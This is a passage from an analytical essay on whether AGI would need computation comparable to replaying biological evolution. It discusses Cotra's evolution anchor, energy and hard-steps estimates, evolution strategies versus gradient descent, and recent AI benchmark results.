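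Cotra's estimate is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. But she allows about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, several times more than their least demanding neuron model. With the Hodgkin–Huxley model, even Cotra's smaller number of neurons would require about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

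Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP as a "soft upper bound" on the computation needed to build advanced AI. If human engineers' designs and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should need no more computation than it did. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. Her other anchors have medians from about 10^28 to 10^37 FLOP and a combined weight of 80%, and she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. In the search claim, the same figure serves as something close to a minimum.

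### The gap between evolution and training runs

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is about 2 × 10^14 times larger. Newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, but even a tenfold increase would close only one of the fourteen orders of magnitude. If training computation grew fivefold every year, it would take about 20 years to close the gap.

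Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, reports slower growth of 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in about 26 years. (The post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which doesn't match Cotra's own derivation.) It also reports that better algorithms make each operation about three times as effective every year. Together, these give growth of 10.7 times a year, which would close the gap in about 14 years. But better training algorithms are a way of avoiding a replay of evolution, not of reducing the computation it would take, so including them assumes that the search claim is false.

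These periods are arithmetic, not forecasts, because growth could not continue for that long with hardware like today's. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take about 7 × 10^28 joules, the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in roughly 13,000 years.

Speed is also a problem, because generations must be simulated in order. To replay 600 million years in one year, with 1,000 updates per neuron per simulated second, a computer would have to update each neuron 6 × 10^11 times per second, about 200 times the clock rate of a fast processor. Adding processors would allow larger populations but would not make each lifetime run faster. A literal replay therefore looks impractical for a long time to come, and AGI would too if the search claim were true.

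### What a simulated world would add

The estimates so far cover only nervous systems. If the environment claim is right, a replay also needs a world about as rich as the real one, which would take more computation to simulate. Sempere objects to Cotra's estimate for this reason. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation has to calculate the surroundings as well as the brain. For instance, training the Go-playing program AlphaGo required keeping track of the board as well as running the network.

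Sempere doesn't know how large or detailed the world would have to be. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might overwhelm any existing supercomputer. One machine built only for weather and climate work runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. The environment would add significantly to the total only if it had to be far more detailed than a weather model, perhaps because it had to respond to every creature in it.

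One reply to Sempere estimates how detailed the simulated environment could be within the existing computing budget. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this allows about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. Each square of ten metres by ten would have about 10^12 FLOP/s for its physics, roughly the power of a good graphics card. The simulation could also use less computation in empty areas.

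This is probably enough for a detailed video game the size of the Earth. It's less clear whether it is enough for the worms that dominate Cotra's estimate. Split among 10^21 worms, the budget is 4,000 FLOP/s each. If simulating the soil around each worm took 10^11 FLOP/s, the speed of a modest graphics card, the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP. The reply's author doubts that the worms matter much and would simulate detailed surroundings only for larger animals. That seems reasonable, but it also undermines the 10^41 FLOP estimate that the environment is supposed to fit within, since nearly all of that estimate comes from counting worms.

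Ahuja and Schmidt tried to calculate how much computation it would take to simulate an adequate environment and made little progress. The Earth doesn't work by performing countable operations, and nobody knows how much more computation today's simulations would need with so many interacting parts. They also noticed that estimating the smallest sufficient world would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is to rely on what evolution took instead of speculating about what might be enough.

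Jennifer Lin (2022) argues in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* that a rerun of evolution needs a space of possible brain designs to search, as well as an environment and bodies that connect the brains to it. Nobody knows how to specify a space that contains a generally intelligent design and is also practical to search. The search can never succeed if the space is too narrow, however much computation it uses, and it may never reach the right region if the space is too broad. Lin does not expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck, although it might take up a significant share of the computation.

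One commenter found Lin's objection well argued but disagreed, saying that 5% would be a generous estimate of the chance that the brain contains some special design that current methods can't reach. The disagreement is partly about intuition, but Lin's point does show that 10^41 FLOP is not a guaranteed upper bound. Evolution's search space was itself a product of evolution, because genomes and the processes by which they build bodies had been developing for billions of years before the first neuron. An estimate that starts with neurons leaves out that earlier evolution.

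*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the blogger meanderingmoose, argues that neurons are the wrong thing to count. When a person learns, brain activity improves the brain itself. Evolution improves DNA, and a neuron's activity affects DNA only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, which a heartbeat or a change in the weather can also do. The post therefore proposes simulating every relevant molecule. It multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by ten billion people, then by a million to allow for other life and the environment. At one calculation per atom per second over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 operations, although the post mistakenly gives 10^70.

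Even 10^60 would be far too low for a real molecular simulation, which typically takes about 10^15 steps per simulated second. But the post gives no reason why intelligence should depend on this much detail. Selection does respond to everything that affects survival, as the post says, but a simulation could often represent those effects much more simply. A simulated creature that starves when it finds no food faces pressure to search well, even if the simulation leaves out the atoms in its stomach. The post itself says there is little reason to think that AI developers will run into the limit it describes.

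### Estimates from energy

Another approach estimates computation from the energy available to life. Ege Erdil first calculated how much computation the Earth's energy could power at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Brains operate far from that limit, and evolution accounts for only a small share of the energy, so he cut the result by many orders of magnitude and settled on about 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper figure. Ahuja and Schmidt instead converted energy into computation at the efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and at that of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. They propose the second figure as a new upper bound, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

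That bound seems too low. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates that 5.7 × 10^30 joules of solar energy were available to all living things over the course of evolution. At the brain's efficiency, this could power about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. Most of that energy went to things other than nervous systems, so the true figure is presumably far lower, but the available energy doesn't rule out a total a thousand times larger than Cotra's.

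Simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself uses. Winfield conjectures that this is true of any nontrivial simulation of a complex system. He estimates that simulating a robot with a nervous system the size of a nematode's takes about 2,000 times as much energy as a small living organism uses. AlphaGo used around 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol in their 2016 match.

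Winfield also estimates the energy needed to artificially evolve an AI equivalent to humans. If simulating and testing one creature takes energy *e*, evolving a population of size *p* for *g* generations takes *g* × *p* × *e*. He puts *e* at 0.1 exajoules for a creature with a brain as complex as a human's, and multiplies this by one million to account for the generations, the population, other species that evolve alongside the creature, and failed runs. The total of 100,000 exajoules is nearly 200 times the energy humanity used in 2010.

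Both of Winfield's inputs are questionable. At Cotra's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, which H100 chips could match with less than a hundred-thousandth of the 0.1 exajoules. The factor of one million is tiny compared with the number of animals that natural selection has tested, and Winfield himself calls it very optimistic. The first error makes the result too high and the second makes it too low, so it is useful mainly as a reminder that evolving a population of large simulated brains would take an enormous amount of energy even with far fewer trials than nature needed.

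### How much an engineer could save

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection was inefficient at producing intelligence because it was not directed at that goal. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, also drive much of selection. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution does not exploit the similar effects that different mutations often have.

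An engineer running an evolutionary search could avoid many of these problems by rewarding intelligence directly, setting a series of gradually harder tests, and intervening when the population gets stuck. A short test might also replace a whole simulated lifetime. Valiant's model of evolution gives another reason to expect that such a search could use less computation than evolution did, since natural selection depends only on an organism's overall success and not on which of its responses were wrong.

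The environment could also require less computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence is the one that imitates nature most closely. An artificial world could, for example, reward abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or excellent eyesight. They also consider giving the evolving creatures robot bodies in the real world, which would remove the need for a simulated environment. But the creatures would have to live in real time, and important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

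Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation all this would save, but suggest it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". These savings would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The first is two billion times the computation used to train Grok 4, while a single H100 chip could perform the last in ten seconds. The lowest figure is implausible, but the range is so wide that evolution's total is a poor guide to how much computation an engineer would need. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make artificial evolution practical in the near future.

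### The cost of luck

All these estimates cover a single run of evolution, on a planet where it succeeded. If a run takes C FLOP and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p runs on average, so the expected total is C/p FLOP. A one-in-a-thousand chance would raise Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^44. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil's correction for luck adds up to six orders of magnitude.

Some writers treat evolution's success as evidence that luck was not very important. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animal minds show that intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution could do this, people can probably do it too before long. Both see evolution's history as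 a reason for optimism about AGI, although the same history is sometimes taken to show that AGI would require too much computation.

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that intelligence can't be very hard to find, so clever engineers should find it by some method. In the other, engineers will reach it by running evolutionary algorithms on fast enough computers. The first requires an independent reason to trust engineers' ingenuity, and the second requires either vast computing power or large gains in efficiency over natural evolution. Both assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

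Our existence may not support that assumption, because of the observation selection effect that Squark relied on. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

How much the effect matters depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people to create. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

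- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who actually exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Before seeing your room number, you consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two end up equally likely.

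Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved doesn't alone distinguish easy evolution from hard evolution, at least if we compare ourselves with other evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. If the two hypotheses began as equally likely, this assumption would make the easy one 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one.

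But almost no evidence could overturn this verdict. Even if biologists discovered facts that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the self-indication assumption would still be practically certain that evolution was easy. The assumption also implies that if there was any prior chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, then it definitely does. Many people would find these consequences hard to accept, so it is better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption.

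### Abilities that evolved more than once

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, is better evidence of how hard an ability is to evolve than our own existence is. Observers must find that every step needed to produce them happened at least once, but they need not find that any step happened twice. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example of a trait that isn't needed to produce observers. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it on Earth would make the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure.

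The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The lineage of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes.

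Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 strengthened the case that birds evolved intelligence separately from mammals. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared brain development in chickens, geckos and mice, and found that similar circuits for processing sensory information form from different regions and at different times. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits independently. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, had changed little since the lineages split, whereas excitatory neurons had diverged much more. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have reached similar abilities through different wiring, while sharing some cell types inherited from a common ancestor.

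This kind of convergence makes it unlikely that evolving a crow's brain from a simple nervous system required extraordinary luck. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between animals like crows and humans, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case all its intelligent descendants shared the same early luck.

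The third possibility is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The intelligent lineages also share a planet and its history, including the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. An engineer trying to build intelligence could mostly ignore luck with asteroids, but might have to account for luck in the design of the first neurons.

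No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that reaching it required a hard step, meaning one that evolution was unlikely to take. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and driven many other species to extinction. The first species to reach this level may usually prevent others from following, so it would be alone even if the step was easy.

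### Replaying evolution in bacteria

Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria, though they can't rerun the evolution of brains. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. The bacteria live on glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to eat citrate in these conditions, after about 31,500 generations.

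The team had frozen samples of the bacteria, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart the population from different points in its past. They reported in 2008 that the ability evolved again in some of the replays, but only in those started from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the crucial step more likely. A step that looks almost impossible from one starting point can therefore be merely rare from another, so the outcome of a single run is a poor guide to p.

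In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained the same ability 46 times by growing *E. coli* in conditions that favoured citrate users more directly. It took as few as 12 to 100 generations, at least 300 times fewer than in Lenski's population. Shulman and Bostrom expect this kind of saving from directed selection. Using a new food is a much simpler change than becoming intelligent, and nobody knows whether a similar speedup is possible for brains.

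### Hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of evolution on Earth that intelligence is probably very rare. He pointed out that intelligence took about as long to evolve as the Earth's whole habitable period, or roughly four billion years out of about 5.5 billion on the figures that Shulman and Bostrom use. There is no obvious reason for these periods to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in the planet's history. If it typically takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it while they are still habitable.

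The model behind this reasoning assumes that evolution had to complete a series of hard steps, each with an average waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick in order, by trial and error, within an hour. If we hear only about people who succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average will have taken them a fraction of an hour, and we couldn't tell it apart from one that takes ten hours on average. We therefore can't tell how hard the steps in our past were from how long they took.

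The timing of human evolution makes it very unlikely that evolution got through hundreds of separate hard steps by luck. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so among planets that complete them within their habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is about (t/T)^n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, only 0.8^7 = 21% of successful planets would have finished this early. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be about two in ten billion.

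Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is consistent with Squark's hypothesis, which requires only one such step. The model also puts no limit on how hard each step was, so it can't rule out a tiny value of p.

However, even if p is very small, a simulation may need less computation than C/p. Suppose there were three hard steps, each with an average waiting time of 100 billion years. A planet that is habitable for five billion years has about a one-in-50,000 chance of completing all three, so restarting from the beginning after each failure would take about 50,000 runs. But an engineer could keep the simulated planet habitable and let a single simulation continue until all three steps were complete. This would take 300 billion simulated years on average, the equivalent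 of only 60 runs.

This shortcut works only if each step is permanent and the simulation can't reach a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible dead end in which the first kind of nervous system to evolve occupies every niche and prevents a better kind from appearing, even though it can never lead to human-level intelligence itself. Waiting longer would not help, and the engineer would have to go back to an earlier point or start again.

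There may also have been no hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright argue that major innovations may have appeared fairly soon after conditions on Earth allowed them. Complex animals, for instance, need plenty of oxygen, which the atmosphere lacked for most of the planet's history. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. Alternatively, the first success may have prevented any others.

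If Mills and colleagues are right, Carter's coincidence can be explained without improbable luck, because life and the planet's surface developed together. An engineer could provide suitable conditions from the start instead of waiting for them. Mills and colleagues reinterpret the record rather than measure p, and they call for research to test their argument. Their explanation would also do little to reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, because much of the waiting it explains happened before there were any nervous systems to simulate.

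## What has been built without simulating evolution

Engineers often respond to the search claim by pointing out that people built aeroplanes without repeating the long evolutionary search that enabled birds to fly. Neural networks are now a better test than aircraft, because people have trained them to do many tasks that once required a human brain. But the most capable networks learned from text that people wrote, so they may still depend heavily on evolution.

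### What engineers took from birds

The pioneers of flight studied birds closely but copied only a few features. In 1799, George Cayley sketched a machine with fixed wings for lift and a separate device for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both. Otto Lilienthal measured the wings of storks and found that curved wings lift better than flat ones. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards and concluded that they keep their balance by twisting their wingtips. He and his brother Orville worked on wings that a pilot could twist with cables, but they did not copy birds' flapping, feathers or muscles.

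The Wright brothers could also compare designs quickly. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than published figures predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings in a few months. In natural selection, the only test of a wing is how many offspring the animal has over its lifetime, and everything else about the animal also affects that number.

Flight is a favourable example, though, because the goal was clear and narrow. An aircraft designer can calculate how much lift a machine needs and see whether it has left the ground, whereas authors disagree about what would count as AGI. Flying is also only one of the things a bird does. No aircraft can land on a twig, find its own food, heal a broken wing and raise young. AGI is a broad goal, more like matching nearly everything a bird does than matching its flight. The history of flight shows that not every evolved ability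 takes an evolutionary search to reproduce, but general intelligence still could.

### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that figures such as the evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, don't help predict how much computation AGI will need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation sounds more reasonable only because we know less about how brains, or future AGIs, use it. Evolution and a team of researchers have even less in common, since researchers think about the problem, invent a program and then train it.

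Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it. Someone who knows nothing can still rerun evolution, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and each useful discovery makes available some method that takes less. People rarely lose such knowledge, so he concludes that an estimate based on rerunning evolution was likely to be too high, and that this was foreseeable before anyone knew which method would succeed. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the estimates to the prediction of a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do the same once they are as big as the Moon.

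A defender of biological estimates can reply that ignorance can make them too low as well as too high. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted AGI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed, which he put at 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AGI did not follow, partly because his estimate was too low. It included the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. Alexander considers this a strong response to Yudkowsky, who could fairly answer that evolution's total, unlike Moravec's figure, comes from a method that requires no understanding at all.

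Yudkowsky's objection removes one reason for believing the search claim. If totals from biology are a poor guide to what engineers will need, evolution's total can't serve as a minimum without further argument. But the objection doesn't show that the real requirement is low. Showing that requires looking at how engineers' methods work and what they have produced.

### Gradients and mutations

A neural network contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. Training starts by measuring the network's error, or loss, on some examples. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Gradient descent uses these results, called the gradient, to change every parameter at once in the direction that reduces the loss, whereas biological mutations are random changes.

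A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has d parameters, and x₁ is the error in the first, x₂ the error in the second, and so on. Let the loss be

L = ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²).

The gradient is the list of errors (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), so subtracting it from the parameters once brings the loss to zero. Real losses take many steps to reduce, but every step still uses information about every parameter. Calculating a gradient typically takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, however many parameters there are.

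Now suppose we use random mutations instead. Let r be the distance from the current parameters to the best ones, so that L = r²/2, and let each mutation move the parameters a distance s in a random direction. When d is large, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one, and a typical mutation moves only about s/√d towards or away from the target. If it happens to go the right way, the new squared distance is about

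r² − 2rs/√d + s².

The middle term is the progress, and the last is the squared distance added by moving sideways. The best mutation size is s = r/√d, which reduces the squared distance by r²/d. A lucky mutation therefore removes only 1/d of the loss, or about a millionth with a million parameters. Counting the unlucky mutations, which the search rejects, halving the loss takes about 1.7 million trials even if every mutation is the best size.

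Each trial returns one number, the score, while the gradient contains d numbers. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) study methods that estimate gradients from pairs of scores, for bowl-shaped losses more general than the one above. They prove that these methods converge at most a factor of √d more slowly than gradient descent, and that this is about the best possible. Because error in these problems typically shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, making up a factor of √d takes roughly d times as many evaluations. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) extends the lower bounds to every adaptive randomised method that uses only exact scores.

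We can't conclude that training is d times as efficient as evolution, because evolution searches through genomes, which are far smaller than a full description of a brain's connections. Populations also test many mutations in parallel, and sexual reproduction can combine the good ones. Gradient descent requires a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, and nobody can write one down for "leaves more descendants". Still, backpropagation calculates at every step how each connection in a network contributed to an error, and evolution had no way to do this for the billions of connections in an animal's brain.

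### Small populations in very large models

Recent experiments complicate the comparison. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models (train them further for a particular task) without calculating any gradients.

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Score the copies on the task.
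3. Average the 30 sets of noise, with positive weights for copies that scored above the average and negative weights for those below it.
4. Move the original model a short way in the resulting direction, then repeat.

With 30 trials per step, the method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, from 31.2% to 66.8%. The best result from standard reinforcement learning, which uses gradients, was 55.1%. The models tested had up to eight billion parameters, and the calculation above suggests that 30 trials per step should achieve almost nothing at that size. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters.

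The likely explanation is that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few directions of change matter much. In the example above, all d directions mattered equally. If only k of them affect the loss, moving in the others does no harm, and the number of trials depends on k instead of d. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta had already found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work about as well as adjusting all the parameters. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites an extreme case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

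Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the number of important directions does not grow in proportion to model size. They support this with tests on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in which small populations continued to include improved copies as the models got larger. They did not measure the curvature of the loss in every direction, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

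It turns out that the copies don't even have to be improvements. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that for much of a training run all 30 copies may do worse than the original, which nevertheless keeps improving. The noise damages every copy, but copies that moved in a good direction suffer less, and averaging picks this out. If we leave out errors in measuring the scores, their model puts the expected gain from one update at about

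αg − α²T/(2N),

where α is the step size, g the steepness of the slope, N the number of copies and T the total curvature over all directions. The first term is the useful movement, and the second is the harm done by the remaining noise.

In the earlier example, g = r and T = d, and with the best step size an update removes a fraction N/d of the loss. Thirty copies then achieve about as much as 30 lucky mutations, so averaging doesn't avoid the problem of dimension. The method needs a small T, and language models seem to have one. Dailey and colleagues calculate that a seven-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, apparently without much harm. They report that Hoy, Wang and Pan measured how far such models drift in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) and found that the distance matches that of a random walk to within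 a few percent.

Some researchers doubt that the method works well. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes direct evolution strategies as "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the best direction and the drift accumulates. It proposes searching only among combinations of a few directions known to reduce the loss. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute some failures of small populations to the way scores are rescaled. Without that rescaling, they got improvements from populations of only two.

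These results weaken the general argument that random variation can't cope with billions of parameters. They give much less support to the idea of evolving a mind from nothing, because the models had already learned from enormous amounts of text by gradient descent. Gan and Isola think this training is part of why improvements are so easy to find nearby. Dailey and colleagues observed the same paradox in a network that started from random parameters, but it had only 60,000 of them and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also a weak test of gradients, because reinforcement learning has to estimate them from a model's sampled answers, whereas the initial training on text can calculate them directly.

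### What trained systems can do

AGI produced by gradient descent would be strong evidence against the search claim, and the newest systems are close enough that people argue about whether this has already happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Its estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

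The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether systems can master unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In mathematics, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The best score on an earlier version of that tier was about 5% in July 2025.

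The same generation of systems still fails at work that experts do routinely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), OpenAI's research agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

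OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that it is. Part of the difficulty is that Astra has two ARC scores, and it is unclear how much of the higher one is due to the model and how much to the software around it. If AGI has to match experts, the failures at research seem disqualifying. The search claim could therefore still be true of AGI, but it is false of a growing list of abilities that people once regarded as signs of general intelligence. Engineers reached these with training runs many orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution anchor.

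### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The computation needed to reach a given level of performance also keeps falling. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that image recognition took 44 times less training computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the requirement for language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and other colleagues, December 2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates of the rate of decline were higher but broadly consistent with the earlier work.

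Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question what such rates mean. Of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, they could attribute less than a hundredfold to improvements that work about equally well at every scale. Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation used. Someone training a small model would therefore have gained much less than someone training a large one, so there may be no single rate of progress.

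Chess programs show a similar pattern. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Alexander, estimates that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. But the 1995 software would have needed far more than 50 times as much computation to match the programs of 2015, because faster hardware eventually stops improving its play much. Carl Shulman, whom Alexander also quotes, argues that hardware has contributed more to AI progress than researchers' labour has, partly because having more computing power for experiments helps researchers discover better methods.

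People keep achieving the same training results with less computation, which is incompatible with one version of the argument from irreducibility. A process can't be irreducible with respect to a result that can be reached with less computation. Past training runs evidently used more computation than their results required, and there is no good reason to think that today's runs use the minimum.

The computation required could stop falling while it is still well above what a practical AGI project could use, and a trend in the computation needed to recognise images or predict text may not extend to abilities that no system has yet. The estimates also leave out some computation. Researchers use a lot of it on experiments before they find a better method, and some small models need little training partly because they learn from the outputs of larger ones. But including this computation would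 still leave the total far below that of evolution. Ten million H100 chips running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 300 billion times less than the evolution anchor.

### What language models inherit

The strongest reply to the engineers is that language models learned from trillions of words written by people whose brains evolved. In Bennett's terms, the models copied logical depth from those people. On this view, comparing a training run with 10^41 FLOP is unfair because evolution has already done most of the computation.

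In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the initial training on internet text as a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gives animals their starting abilities. He discussed the idea in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which is too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Engineers can't run evolution, so they give a model a starting point by having it imitate human writing. Karpathy thinks the result is a different kind of intelligence from an animal's, and that memorising so much text may get in the way of thinking. He told Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

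Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had been more critical in an interview with Patel the month before. He said that language models learn to mimic what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals and learns from the consequences of its actions. He expects language models to be a dead end and sees human text as a distraction from learning by experience. He also suggested that understanding a squirrel's mind would get us most of the way to understanding a human's. Karpathy replied in his essay that animals are a poor model for learning from scratch, because so much of what they can do is present at birth.

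Neither Sutton nor Karpathy argued that engineers must simulate evolution, but their disagreement matters for the search claim. Evolution's contribution is replaceable if Sutton is right that agents can learn what they need from experience. But if Karpathy is right that animals depend on what evolution built in, an agent without it might learn far too slowly, and engineers would have to find an equivalent.

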